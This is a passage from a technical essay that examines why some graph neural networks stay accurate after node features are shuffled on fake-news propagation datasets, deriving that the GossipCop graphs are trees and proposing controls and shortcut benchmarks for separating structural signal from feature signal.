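Karn and Jensen also shuffled node features across the whole dataset and retrained the models. On GossipCop, GAT and GraphSAGE fell to chance (50 per cent), while GCN and GNNCL stayed at around 80 per cent. GCN had scored 91 per cent on intact graphs, so it kept nearly three quarters of its lead over chance. The abstract's claim that performance "collapses" under feature shuffling therefore describes GCN poorly.

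Karn and Jensen offer two explanations. In the results section, they suggest that GCN and GNNCL picked up differences in graph size or density between fake and real stories. In the discussion, they suggest that the two models may be overfitting to residual statistics of the node features, or may have inductive biases that match spurious patterns.

The second explanation cannot really explain the result on its own. After a complete shuffle across the dataset, the feature vectors in every graph are random draws from the same pool, and only their number can still depend on the label. An inductive bias, which is a tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others, affects which signals a model finds but cannot supply information that the data do not contain. Overfitting would raise accuracy on the training graphs, not on held-out ones. Luck is also implausible, since a GossipCop fold contains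 about 546 graphs and guessing would rarely give an accuracy more than four percentage points from 50 per cent.

Unless the shuffle was incomplete or used the labels by mistake, the surviving accuracy must come from structure, which includes the number of nodes. Structure alone therefore predicts the label on GossipCop fairly well. Adding it to the features improves accuracy little because the features already give more than 90 per cent, so the structural signal is redundant. "Negligible" is a fair description of what the edges add to the features, but it is misleading if applied to how much structure reveals about the label.

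Shuffling hurt performance more on PolitiFact. Karn and Jensen attribute this partly to the dataset's more informative structure and the weaker link between its features and labels. But both should make the drop smaller, because shuffling would remove less useful information and the models could rely more on structure. More likely, about 280 training graphs are too few for learning a structural signal amid 768 columns of noise.

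### Size and density are the same signal

GossipCop's totals show that "graph size or density" is really a single explanation. The dataset has 314,262 nodes, 5,464 graphs and 308,798 edges, and 314,262 − 5,464 = 308,798. A connected graph with *n* nodes needs at least *n* − 1 edges. If all the graphs are connected, the total leaves no edges to spare, so each graph has exactly *n* − 1 and is a tree, a connected graph without cycles. Density is the number of edges *m* divided by the number of possible edges, which gives

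$$\text{density}=\frac{m}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{2}{n}$$

A GossipCop graph with 20 nodes always has a density of 0.1, and one with 100 nodes always has a density of 0.02. Average degree, $2-2/n$, also depends only on the number of nodes, $n$.

Karn and Jensen's count of 41,740 nodes for PolitiFact's 314 graphs is probably a typing error. They list 40,740 edges, which would be 686 too few for every graph to be connected. Dou and colleagues, who built the dataset, list 41,054 nodes, and 41,054 − 314 is exactly 40,740, the number of edges expected if every graph is a tree. The average of 131 nodes per graph in both papers also fits the lower count. The dataset's documentation in PyTorch Geometric (*torch_geometric.datasets.UPFD*) confirms that the graphs in both collections are trees.

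Some other structural measurements are uninformative on trees. *Enhancing Fake-News Detection with Node-Level Topological Features* (2025) added each node's degree and clustering coefficient to its features in these datasets. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are joined to each other. A tree has no triangles, so this coefficient is always zero and only the degree could have helped.

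Trees of equal size can still differ in shape. Karn and Jensen measure this with the normalised root degree, the number of edges at the article divided by the largest number possible:

$$\text{normalised root degree}=\frac{\deg(\text{root})}{n-1}$$

The share of users joined directly to the article is 1 for a star with the article at its hub and 1/57 for a chain of 58 nodes with the article at one end. The mean is 0.771 on GossipCop and 0.614 on PolitiFact. A GossipCop graph with 58 nodes and the average share would have 44 users joined directly to the article and 13 further away. Models could in principle use the arrangement of those 13, so size is not the only structural signal that could explain the 80 per cent. The share also depends partly on size, since it is always 1 for a story with only one sharer.

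### Controls that would separate the explanations

Four controls that take little compute could show where the surviving accuracy comes from. The first is a classifier that receives only the number of nodes. The second repeats the shuffle after matching the classes on size, for example by pairing each fake story with a real one that has the same number of nodes and discarding unpaired stories. The third gives every node identical features. The fourth assigns labels to graphs at random before any other step, to test the experimental procedure itself. The table gives the expected accuracy on GossipCop under three explanations.

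| Control | Size explains the 80% | Tree shape explains it | The shuffle leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes only | about 80 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Shuffled features, classes matched on size | about 50 | about 80 | about 80 |
| Constant features | about 80 | about 80 | about 50 |
| Random labels | 50 | 50 | above 50 if the shuffle used the labels |

Intermediate results would suggest a mixture. The constant-feature control also needs a model that can detect size or shape when all features are identical. A model that only takes plain averages would score 50 per cent whatever the explanation.

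Karn and Jensen plot the sizes of fake and real graphs, but a visible difference between the two distributions does not show that size can classify 80 per cent of individual stories correctly. *A Kernel of Truth* (Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes, 2020) tested whether true and false rumours on Twitter could be told apart by how they spread, using cascades of at least 600 nodes. Earlier research had found that size and depth differed significantly between true and false rumours, but in this study size, depth and root degree predicted truth about as well as a baseline with no information, which had an F1 score of 0.16.

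A method that counts small patterns in the cascade did better, scoring 0.27. The score rose to 0.77 when Rosenfeld and colleagues labelled each node with roughly how many accounts that user followed. This number describes the user rather than the cascade, so it counts as a node feature here. Testing a model on the same numbers without any edges would show how much of the improvement depended on the pattern of sharing.

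Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, ran something very close to a size-only control on three other Twitter datasets. The posts fall into four roughly equal classes, so guessing gives about 25 per cent. A random forest given only the number of comments and reposts scored 43.0 per cent on Twitter15 and 43.3 on Twitter16. The best existing model in their comparison, a GNN, scored 42.8 and 44.3 on the same splits. When the forest also received the length of time over which people responded, it scored 55.6 per cent on Twitter16, 11 points above the GNN.

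Wu and Hooi attribute this to the way the datasets were assembled. To balance the classes, the creators of Twitter15 and Twitter16 merged posts from several collections. One collection in Twitter16 contributed only true rumours, which happened to spread quickly and draw few responses. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, predicting labels from the number of responses gave 23.2 per cent, no better than guessing. Selection may have affected GossipCop too. *Hierarchical Propagation Networks for Fake News Detection* (2019) reports 6,945 true and 3,684 fake GossipCop stories with sharing data in the original repository, while the benchmark has 2,732 of each. If the omitted stories differed in size from those kept, the selection could partly explain the relation between size and label.

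Size matching also has a precedent. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, re-examined reports that false and true news spread through Twitter in differently shaped cascades. The differences disappeared when they compared only cascades of the same size. False stories had spread to more people, and larger cascades tend to have different shapes.

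Karn and Jensen describe the opposite tendency on GossipCop, where the spread of fake stories often "halts quickly". If fake stories therefore have smaller graphs, a model that learned from GossipCop to label small graphs as fake would do worse than chance on data like Juul and Ugander's. Han and colleagues found that GNNs trained on one fake-news dataset can perform poorly on another, although graph size is only one possible reason.

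### Cliques against stars

Karn and Jensen also built artificial graphs in which they controlled both signals. Graphs in one class were cliques, or nearly so, with every node joined to every other, and graphs in the other class were stars. They trained GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and an MLP under four conditions:

| Node features | MLP | GNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: drawn from a different distribution for each class | near-perfect | near-perfect |
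| Clean, then shuffled across the dataset | chance | "relatively stable" |
| Noisy: 20% corrupted | worse than the GNNs | better than the MLP |
| Random noise only | chance | well above the MLP, GAT best |

The experiment works as a positive control. If the GNNs had failed on shuffled features here, their failure on GossipCop would not have been evidence about its structure, because they might have been unable to use any structure. GAT scored highest when the artificial graphs contained only structural information, but it fell to chance on GossipCop with shuffled features. Its failure on GossipCop must therefore involve the particular signal that GCN and GNNCL used there.

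But a clique with 20 nodes has 190 edges and a star with 20 nodes has 19, so counting edges would separate the classes perfectly. Edge counts can't separate GossipCop's trees of the same size, because every tree with 20 nodes has 19 edges. A closer comparison to GossipCop would use stars and two-hub trees of the same size. If GAT failed to separate those, we could conclude little from its failure on GossipCop about whether tree shape predicts the label there.

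The size of the GNNs' advantage is also puzzling. According to the paper's conclusion, they outperform the MLP by up to 20 per cent when the features are noisy or randomised. If the MLP was at chance on shuffled features, a lead of 20 points would put the GNNs at 70 per cent at most, which is hardly stable given their near-perfect accuracy before shuffling.

The interpretation of the noisy condition also depends on how the features were corrupted. If the corruption affected a random fifth of the nodes in each graph, the MLP's averaging should have removed most of it. If it gave a fifth of the graphs the other class's features throughout, the MLP could not have got much above 80 per cent, and a 20-point lead would make sense. The second design would test whether GNNs can use structure to classify graphs correctly despite misleading features. The paper describes the corruption as applying to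 nodes, which suggests the first design.

### Events and publishers as shortcuts

Node features can contain shortcuts too, and a feature shuffle does not distinguish them from the intended signal. Wu and Hooi found an example in the text of Twitter15, a rumour dataset. Its creators collected posts by searching for keywords about news events, then gave every post about an event the same label. The largest event was the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it are labelled true, and 78 contain his name. A random split puts some of these posts in the training data and others in the test data, so a model can label the test posts correctly by recognising his name.

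Wu and Hooi then split the data so that no event appeared in both the training and test sets, and retrained eight existing models. The best accuracy fell from 89.2 to 42.8 per cent on Twitter15, from 90.2 to 44.3 on Twitter16 and from 69.2 to 43.4 on PHEME. Shortcuts may not account for the whole drop, since new events also bring new vocabulary and would make the task harder for any model. Text-only models and models that used the sharing graph both lost much of their accuracy. A simple network that averaged the words of each post and its comments did better than all eight on Twitter15.

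To improve on these results, Wu and Hooi added features from other posts by the same publisher. This raised accuracy 19 points above the best existing model on Twitter15 and 21 points above it on Twitter16. They describe this as learning a publisher's style and credibility, and the added features did help with new events. But for most publishers in Twitter15, almost all posts have the same label, so the model could predict the label just by recognising the publisher. That might be a sensible way to judge a known account, but it wouldn't work for a new one.

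GossipCop could have both problems. Karn and Jensen balanced their folds by label, but stories about the same celebrity, or shares by the same user, can still appear in both training and validation data. The MLP's 90.8 per cent accuracy shows that features are enough to predict the labels under that split. Keeping each event and its users within a single fold, as far as the overlaps allow, would show how much of that accuracy carries over to new stories and users.

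## Why architectures respond differently to the same shuffle

When features were shuffled across GossipCop, a GCN stayed at about 80 per cent accuracy, while GAT and GraphSAGE fell to chance. All three were trained on the same graphs, so the difference must come from the networks or their training. Part of it may come from the arithmetic of the update rules, because some rules turn meaningless features into information about a graph's structure, while others largely cancel that information out.

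### What the shared mean reveals

After a complete shuffle across the dataset, each node's vector is a random draw from one pool. The vectors no longer say anything about the label, but they still have a common mean, $\mu$. Without the learned weights and the nonlinear function, one layer gives node *v*

$$h_v=\sum_u c_{vu}\,x_u,\qquad \mathbb E[h_v]=\Big(\sum_u c_{vu}\Big)\mu$$

where *u* runs over *v* and its neighbours, and $c_{vu}$ is the weight that the architecture gives to node *u*. The expected output is the common mean multiplied by the total weight. If that total depends on the edges, so does the output.

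In a plain average the weights add up to one, so the multiplier is 1 at every node of every graph. The same is true of GraphSAGE, whose two halves are a node's own vector and an average of its neighbours' vectors. GAT is a small exception. Its attention weights also add up to one, but they depend on the features, so the expected output can change with the number of neighbours. Suppose features are +1 or −1 with equal probability and attention gives a +1 three times the weight of a −1. The expected output is then 0 for a node on its own, 0.25 for a node with one neighbour, and close to 0.5 for a node with very many. This hardly matters in a star, because each outer node always averages two vectors, its own and the hub's.

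The weights in a GCN do not add up to one. Node *u* gets the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's degree plus one. In a star of *n* nodes, $\tilde d$ is *n* at the hub and 2 everywhere else. The total weight is therefore $1/n+(n-1)/\sqrt{2n}$ at the hub and $1/2+1/\sqrt{2n}$ at each outer node. Mean pooling averages these totals, and the multiplier for the whole graph is

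$$\frac1n\left[\frac1n+\frac{n-1}{2}+\frac{2(n-1)}{\sqrt{2n}}\right]$$

This multiplier is 0.86 for a star of 10 nodes and 0.64 for a star of 100, and it approaches 0.5 as the star grows. A classifier that receives the pooled vector can estimate the size of the star from how far $\mu$ has shrunk. A second layer weakens the effect. With no nonlinearity, the multipliers become 0.92 and 0.81.

The multiplier also depends on the graph's shape. With 58 nodes, the average size of a GossipCop graph, the multiplier is 0.67 for a star, 0.73 for a tree with two equal hubs joined to each other, and almost exactly 1 for a chain. If all nodes have the same degree, it is 1 at any size. A GCN that stays accurate after the shuffle could therefore be using size, shape or both.

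GIN adds up the vectors, so its multiplier at each node is the degree plus one. In a tree, the average multiplier is $3-2/n$, which varies little with size, rising only from 2.8 at 10 nodes to 2.98 at 100. A second round of adding makes a much larger difference in stars, where the average becomes 13.6 at 10 nodes and 104 at 100.

The closest published work is Dehmamy, Barabási and Yu's *Understanding the Representation Power of Graph Neural Networks in Learning Graph Topology* (2019). They set every feature to 1 and trained one-layer networks to output the degree of each node in artificial graphs of 20 nodes. A network that summed the values of each node's neighbours learned this perfectly from as few as 50 training samples. One that averaged them failed however many samples it had, because the average of any number of ones is 1. Dehmamy and colleagues also prove that quantities involving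 longer paths generally need more layers, which is consistent with the effect of a second round in a star.

The same thing happens on real data. REDDIT-B has no node features, so Xu and colleagues gave every node the same features. A network that summed over neighbours reached 92.4 per cent accuracy, while one that averaged reached 50.0 per cent, no better than guessing. Anyone who had tried only the averaging network would have concluded that the edges were useless.

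Zhang and Xie (2019), in *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation*, got the same 50.00 per cent accuracy from a GAT with mean pooling. They prove that attention cannot distinguish a set of neighbours from the same set repeated several times. When they changed the update rule to preserve the number of neighbours, accuracy rose to about 93 per cent. Adding node degrees as features to the original GAT raised it to only 76.7 per cent.

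The "GCN" that Xu and colleagues tested also scored 50.0 on REDDIT-B, but it was the simplified version that takes a plain mean, so the result does not apply to Kipf and Welling's rule.

This requires $\mu$ to differ from zero. If an experimenter replaces the features with noise centred on zero, the first layer has no nonzero mean to multiply. Later layers can still be affected, because a layer may add a learned constant to every node, which the next layer then multiplies by its total weight.

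### Sum and maximum pooling

The choice of pooling can matter more than the update rule. If a network averages over neighbours and then uses sum pooling, the expected result is $n\mu$, where $n$ is the number of nodes and $\mu$ is the mean node feature. This is ten times as large for 100 nodes as for 10, even if the graphs have no edges.

Maximum pooling reveals graph size in a different way, because the largest of many random draws tends to be larger than the largest of a few. For features that follow a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is 1.54 among 10 nodes and 2.51 among 100. The maximum depends on size even if the mean is zero, but not if all the features are identical.

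### What the spread reveals

In an edge-blind model with mean pooling, graph size affects the variance of the pooled vector but not its expected value. If the entries of each vector have variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of *n* independent vectors has variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each entry. The pooled vector of a large graph therefore tends to lie closer to $\mu$ than that of a small one.

Hundreds of entries together give a good estimate of *n*, although a single entry gives a poor one because it can be near the mean by luck. With *d* independent, normally distributed entries, the squared distance from $\mu$ has an expected value of $d\sigma^2/n$ and a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$. For *d* = 768 that is about 5 per cent, so even a model without edges could in principle estimate the number of nodes with roughly that error. Real text features are strongly correlated, which makes the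 estimate worse. If they varied in only 20 independent directions, the error would be about 32 per cent.

The table shows the results of both calculations on star graphs, using one layer, mean pooling and no nonlinearity. The figures come from the update rules alone, not from measurements of trained networks. Variance is in multiples of $\sigma^2$.

| Update rule | Multiplier on the mean, 10 nodes | 100 nodes | Variance, 10 nodes | 100 nodes |
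|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no edges) | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Plain average, or GAT with equal attention | 1 | 1 | 0.244 | 0.248 |
| GCN | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 2.98 | 1.36 | 1.04 |

On stars, averaging over neighbours removes almost all the information available to a model that ignores edges. After one layer, the hub's vector makes up half of each outer node's vector, and so nearly half of the pooled average, whatever the size of the star. The variance of that average stays at about a quarter because it comes mostly from the hub's vector. GraphSAGE keeps more of the information than GAT because it also passes on each node's own vector, and that half behaves like the row without edges.

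How well a GCN could distinguish the sizes depends on how large $\mu$ is compared with the standard deviation of the features in the same direction. If $\mu$ is three times as large, a simple threshold on the pooled value would distinguish stars of 10 and 100 nodes about 96 per cent of the time. If the two are equal, the threshold would be right about 72 per cent of the time.

The spread can also explain how GAT did so well on Karn and Jensen's artificial graphs, where it had to tell cliques from stars using noise features and mean pooling. With 20 nodes, equal attention and standard normal features, every node in a clique averages all 20 vectors, and the result has a standard deviation of 0.22. Each outer node in a star averages only two vectors, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71. Both results have an expected value of zero, so pooling them directly would not separate the classes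 by their means. But a network usually applies a nonlinear function first, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With that function, the average becomes 0.09 for the clique and 0.27 for the star. These graphs have 32 features, and averaging over 32 independent entries leaves random variation of only about 0.02 for the clique and 0.05 for the star.

The same calculation gives 0.27 for a star of 10 nodes and 0.28 for a star of 100. A GAT can therefore separate cliques from stars easily, but it has very little signal for distinguishing stars of different sizes.

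Random features can reveal finer structure too. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so if two nodes each add up their neighbours' vectors, the inner product of the two sums is large only to the extent that the same vectors occur in both. It therefore estimates how many neighbours the nodes share. *Pure Message Passing Can Estimate Common Neighbor for Link Prediction* (2023) uses this property and proves that further rounds of message passing count walks between the nodes.

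Averaging networks can extract only limited information from large graphs. *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of random graph models, the output of any network built on weighted averages, including GATs, approaches a constant as the graphs grow. *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similar result for mean aggregation with random features and mean pooling. Two large graphs from the same random model therefore get nearly the same output, even if one is twice the size of the other. Graphs from different models can still approach different constants, and a graph of 58 nodes may be far from the limit.

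### How far this explains the fake-news result

GossipCop's graphs are trees, and most are close to stars. In such graphs, a GCN with mean pooling receives information about size through both the mean and the spread, while a GAT receives almost none. GNNCL, the other network that stayed near 80 per cent, sums vectors when it pools, which could also reveal size, so the calculation fits all three results.

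This explanation fits GraphSAGE less well. GraphSAGE could have learned something about size from the spread of the nodes' own vectors, but it scored no better than chance. Perhaps the correlated features left too little signal, or training didn't find it because the network would have had to learn a distance from $\mu$ and not just a weighted sum.

The larger problem is that Karn and Jensen state the pooling method for their artificial data but not for GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE on the real datasets. If those networks used sum or maximum pooling, size was available to all three, and the update rule alone would not explain why two failed. Karn and Jensen attribute GCN's result to "global aggregation", but a GCN layer combines the same neighbours as a GAT layer and differs only in the weights. Retraining the GCN with a plain average in place of its usual weights would test the calculation directly.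 If the shared mean is responsible, most of the accuracy that remains after shuffling should disappear.

### Learning from edges that mean nothing

Networks also differ in how much they rely on structure that contains no information. The main study of this is *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. In its coin-flip experiment, described earlier, random edges lowered a network's accuracy by three points even though the label depended only on the node features.

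Each graph had 20 nodes with 128 random features each. The network had separate weights for a node's own features and for its neighbours', so it could have ignored the edges by setting the neighbour weights to zero. It had about 16,000 parameters and at most 4,000 training graphs, so many parameter settings could fit the training data perfectly. The experiment tests which of these settings training tends to produce.

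For a linear network with one layer and sum pooling, the theory gives an exact answer. Trained by gradient descent on data that it can separate, the network approaches a solution of

$$\min_{w_1,w_2}\ \lVert w_1\rVert^2+\lVert w_2\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\Big[w_1\cdot\sum_i x_i+w_2\cdot\sum_i\deg(i)\,x_i\Big]\ge 1$$

for every training graph, where *y* is the label, +1 or −1. This is a max-margin problem. It asks for the smallest weights that put every training graph on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed margin. The first sum contains all the information about the label. The second is the same sum with each node weighted by its degree.

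The network can use smaller weights on the second sum because that sum is larger. In the earlier example, every node has three edges and the second sum is three times the plain sum. Suppose the network needs a total weight of *v* on the plain sum. If it ignores the edges, $w_1=v$ and the squared length of the weights is $\lVert v\rVert^2$. If it sets $w_1=0.1v$ and $w_2=0.3v$, the total is still 0.1*v* + 3 × 0.3*v* = *v*, but the squared length is only a tenth as large. Gradient descent therefore ends up using the edges, although ignoring them would fit the training data equally well.

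Weighting nodes by degree does no harm in a regular graph, where all nodes have the same degree and so count equally. In the experiment's random graphs, the average degree is 9.5, but individual nodes typically deviate from it by about two edges. The degree-weighted sum therefore equals 9.5 times the plain sum plus an error that depends on which nodes have more edges. Using this sum lets the network keep its weights small but introduces that error.

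In experiments that changed only the type of graph and kept the features and labels the same, networks trained on regular graphs did best at every training set size. These networks put more weight on neighbours than on the nodes themselves. A large neighbour weight is therefore weak evidence that the edges have misled a network.

The damage can be worse if the graphs change after training. *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* proves that, for some distributions of training and test graphs with the same features and labelling rule, the linear network has a test error of at least a quarter even after training on infinite data. The proof uses regular graphs for training and stars for testing. If every training node has five edges, the network learns to multiply each node's features by 1 + 5 × the node's degree. In a star of 20 nodes, this weight is 96 for the hub and 6 for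 each outer node. If the hub contributes −1 to the true sum and the other nodes together contribute +5, the correct label is positive, but the network computes −96 + 30 = −66 and predicts a negative label. As the star grows, the hub determines the network's output while its share of the true sum shrinks towards zero.

If the test graphs are also regular, the theorem instead implies that the network makes no errors, whatever their degree, because its scores change in size but keep the same sign as in training. In a simulation with 20-node graphs, a network trained on regular graphs with five edges per node was 100 per cent accurate on regular graphs with 10 or 15 edges per node, and also on graphs with random edges. Accuracy was 93.2 to 98.0 per cent on graphs grown by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, and 75.9 per cent on star graphs.

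Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with graph size in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*. A one-layer network can count edges in graphs of any size, but it fails to learn this if the training graphs are too alike. Suppose they all have 10 nodes and 15 edges. The network can get the right answer by counting edges, by multiplying the number of nodes by 1.5, or by a suitable mixture of the two. Nothing makes training from a random start end at pure edge counting, and either of the other methods will fail on graphs with a different ratio of edges to nodes. A network that learns to infer size from shuffled features could likewise fail on graphs larger than those in its training set.

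These theorems cover simple linear networks, but the experiments showed similar trends in GIN, GAT and a graph transformer. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) offers a related explanation: edges smooth out the differences between neighbouring nodes, which can make a network rely more on patterns specific to the training graphs.

Graph overfitting also complicates comparisons with structure-agnostic baselines, because a network may score below a model without edges even when the edges are useful. On Proteins, a dataset of protein graphs, a network with separate neighbour weights scored 73.1 per cent with the original edges, and a model without edges scored 74.1. The first network reached 75.5 per cent when the researchers made the graphs more regular by adding edges between low-degree nodes and marked which edges were original. These differences are about as large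 as the reported variation, but the same change raised average scores for all four architectures on all 11 datasets, so it probably does help networks use the graphs' original structure. Gomes, Nowe and Vrancx (2025), in *Understanding Feature/Structure Interplay in Graph Neural Networks*, similarly conclude that an MLP can often beat a GNN whose built-in assumptions do not match the graph.

### Architectures that cannot ignore the graph

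A standard GCN cannot ignore its edges. It combines a node's vector with those of its neighbours and then multiplies the result by a single weight matrix, so setting that matrix to zero would remove the node's own features along with its neighbours'. GraphSAGE has separate weights for the node and its neighbours, so it can drop the neighbours entirely by setting their weights to zero. GIN can nearly do the same if $\epsilon$ is learned, by making it so large that the node's own vector far outweighs the others, but not if $\epsilon$ is fixed at zero. A GAT would have to learn to put almost all its attention weight on the node itself.

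If rewiring edges changes the predictions of a GraphSAGE model, training has given some weight to the neighbours. A GCN's predictions can change simply because every layer mixes in the neighbours, so the change is weaker evidence that the model learned anything useful from them.

Mixing a node with its neighbours may also explain a recent result on node classification. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *When Design Rules Break*, compared versions of GIN that differed only in whether they summed or averaged over neighbours. Some of their datasets are Facebook friendship networks from American colleges, where the task is to predict each person's recorded gender. They then replaced the personal features with Gaussian noise and retrained the models. The table gives the summing version's lead in percentage points.

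| Network | Average number of friends | Lead with real features | Lead with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed | 38.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Johns Hopkins | 70.5 | 10.3 | 15.5 |
| Amherst | 90.4 | 9.3 | 19.0 |

With noise, the lead was statistically significant on all three. Two larger networks ran out of memory. Sharma and Sharma conclude that the advantage comes from the graph's structure, and suggest that the real features may have partly hidden it.

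Another possible reason for the increase is that GIN adds a node's own vector to the combined vector of its neighbours. For a person with 70 friends and noise features of standard deviation 1, averaging over friends reduces the standard deviation to about 0.12, so the person's own noise obscures anything useful in the average. With summing, the friends' part has a standard deviation of about 8.4 and dominates. The imbalance grows with the number of friends, and so did the increase in the lead, which was 2.7 points at Reed, 5.2 at Johns Hopkins and 9.7 at Amherst, but three networks are too few to establish a trend.

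This cannot be the whole explanation for the advantage of summing. Sharma and Sharma also compared a GCN with its usual weights against one that summed, using the real features, and summing scored 7.5 to 20.8 points higher on four of the Facebook networks. In a GCN, a well-connected node's own vector counts for very little, so it could not have outweighed its friends' vectors. The effect of depth is also unclear. With one layer, summing did better on every Facebook network they could test, but with two or more, its lead disappeared or reversed on three of the four. That is hard to reconcile with the main results, which also come from two-layer models.

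Averaging sometimes beats summing, as it did by 10.5 points on Minesweeper, where the task is to find the mines in a grid. A model can also use the random vectors in these single-graph tasks to identify nodes, which would not help on new graphs, so we shouldn't expect the lead to be the same size in graph classification.

### When one architecture collapses

A low score can also come from training. On the Amazon Computers network, with its real features, Sharma and Sharma's summing GIN scored 82.9 per cent and the averaging version scored 37.3. When they added batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network on a similar scale, the gap shrank from 45.6 points to 6.3. Most of the gap therefore came from the scale of the numbers during training rather than from information lost by averaging.

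Accuracy after a shuffle depends on both the model and the dataset. An architecture can fall to chance even when the dataset contains a strong structural signal, as the networks that averaged did on REDDIT-B. If an architecture stays accurate, the dataset contains some signal that this network, with its pooling and training, was able to use. A study of the dataset alone should therefore try several update rules and pooling methods, including at least one network that sums over neighbours, and check that each can learn a planted example of the kind of structural signal being tested. A study of a particular GAT has to test that GAT, because a GCN's score on the same shuffled graphs may come from weights that the GAT does not have.

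## Testing with shortcuts whose strength is known

After shuffling features or rewiring edges in real data, an experimenter has to work out what the change destroyed. An alternative is to build graphs in which the intended signal and a planted shortcut are separate parts. The experimenter makes the two agree in most of the training graphs and breaks that agreement in the test graphs. A model that learned the intended signal should stay accurate on the test graphs, whereas one that learned the shortcut should lose accuracy, and the size of the drop indicates how heavily the model relied on the shortcut.

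If the training data contain a few graphs in which the two parts disagree, the test graphs are not entirely new to the model, so the extrapolation objection to shuffling is weaker here. But like any test that requires retraining, this design can't examine an existing model.

### Houses on ladders

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced Spurious-Motif, a dataset of artificial graphs that researchers still use, for instance in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026). Each graph consists of a base, which is a tree, a ladder or a wheel, and a small motif attached to it, which is a cycle, a house (a square with a triangle on top) or a crane. The label is the type of motif, so a model should ignore the base. In the training data, however, the base depends on the motif:

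$$P(\text{base }j\mid\text{motif }i)=\begin{cases}b & \text{if } j=i\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-b}{2} & \text{if } j\neq i\end{cases}$$

Tree bases match cycle motifs, ladders match houses and wheels match cranes. The bias *b* is the share of graphs with a matching pair. At *b* = 1/3 the base contains no information about the motif, and at *b* = 1 it determines the motif. The test graphs combine motifs and bases at random.

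*Cooperative Classification and Rationalization for Graph Generalization* (2024) uses 3,000 training graphs. With that many graphs and *b* = 0.9, about 1,000 contain a house, and about 900 of those have a ladder as their base, 50 a tree and 50 a wheel. A rule that uses only the base classifies about 2,700 of the training graphs correctly but only a third of the test graphs, while a rule that uses only the motif is always right on both.

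Suppose a model follows the base in a random fraction *q* of graphs and the motif in the rest. It goes wrong only when it follows a base that does not match, so

$$\text{training accuracy}=1-(1-b)\,q,\qquad \text{test accuracy}=1-\tfrac23\,q$$

With *b* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, training accuracy is 95 per cent and test accuracy is 67 per cent. The experimenter could calculate *q* from the test accuracy, but only if the shortcut causes all the errors.

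A model's wrong answers help to check this. A model that relies on the base will classify a house on a wheel as a crane, whereas a model that cannot tell the motifs apart should predict "cycle" about as often as "crane". Sui and colleagues checked errors this way on a similar dataset, where most houses in the training data were on trees. When their GCN misclassified some other motif on a tree, it mostly predicted "house".

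The next table shows the accuracies that Wu and colleagues measured for an ordinary GNN on Spurious-Motif in its last column. The second and third columns follow from the formula above. The third uses a measure from *Investigating the Interplay between Features and Structures in Graph Learning* (Castellana and Errica, 2023), which divides the information that a node feature provides about the label by the feature's entropy, its total information content. Here the base takes the place of the feature.

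| Bias *b* | Accuracy of the base alone in training (%) | Informativeness of the base | Test accuracy of the GNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 33 | 0 | 43.0 ± 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.05 | 39.7 ± 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 0.25 | 38.9 ± 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.64 | 33.6 ± 1.0 |

Even without a shortcut in the training data, the GNN reached only 43 per cent test accuracy, probably in part because Wu and colleagues also gave some test graphs larger bases than the training graphs had. Larger bases make the task harder even for a model that ignores the shortcut. The shortcut's effect at *b* = 0.9 should therefore be measured as the difference from 43.0, which is 9.4 points. Comparing test accuracy with training accuracy would be misleading.

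The dataset is also a crude test because the GNN started less than ten points above guessing and so had little accuracy to lose. At *b* = 0.9, its accuracy matched that of a model that follows the base, but random guessing would give the same accuracy.

The dataset that Sui and colleagues built has 8,000 graphs with four motifs (house, cycle, grid and diamond) and two kinds of base, trees and random graphs with a few well-connected nodes. The bias *b* is the share of houses that have a tree as their base. For the other motifs, that share is 1 − *b*. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unbiased test graphs.

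| Network | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.5 (no bias) | *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.9 | 90.9 | 86.0 |
| GAT | 84.6 | 92.7 | 87.6 |
| GIN | 87.5 | 96.7 | 89.6 |

Sui and colleagues conclude that GNNs with better accuracy on unbiased data tend to learn more shortcut features. GIN lost the most accuracy, 9.2 points at *b* = 0.1 and 7.1 at *b* = 0.9. But it was still the most accurate of the three at both values of *b*, so it is the best choice among them for biased data.

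The drops are small because the shortcut is weak. With two kinds of base and four motifs, the base alone gives at most 45 per cent training accuracy at *b* = 0.9, since it doesn't distinguish cycles, grids and diamonds. The networks had to learn the motifs to do any better. A bias of 0.9 creates a much stronger shortcut in Spurious-Motif, where the base alone gives 90 per cent.

At *b* = 0.1 the two bases swap roles, so the base is as informative as at 0.9, but all three networks lost one to three points more accuracy at 0.1 than at 0.9. Perhaps GNNs recognise some bases more easily than others. Chance might also explain the difference, since the published figures include no measure of variation between runs.

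### Colour cues and their size

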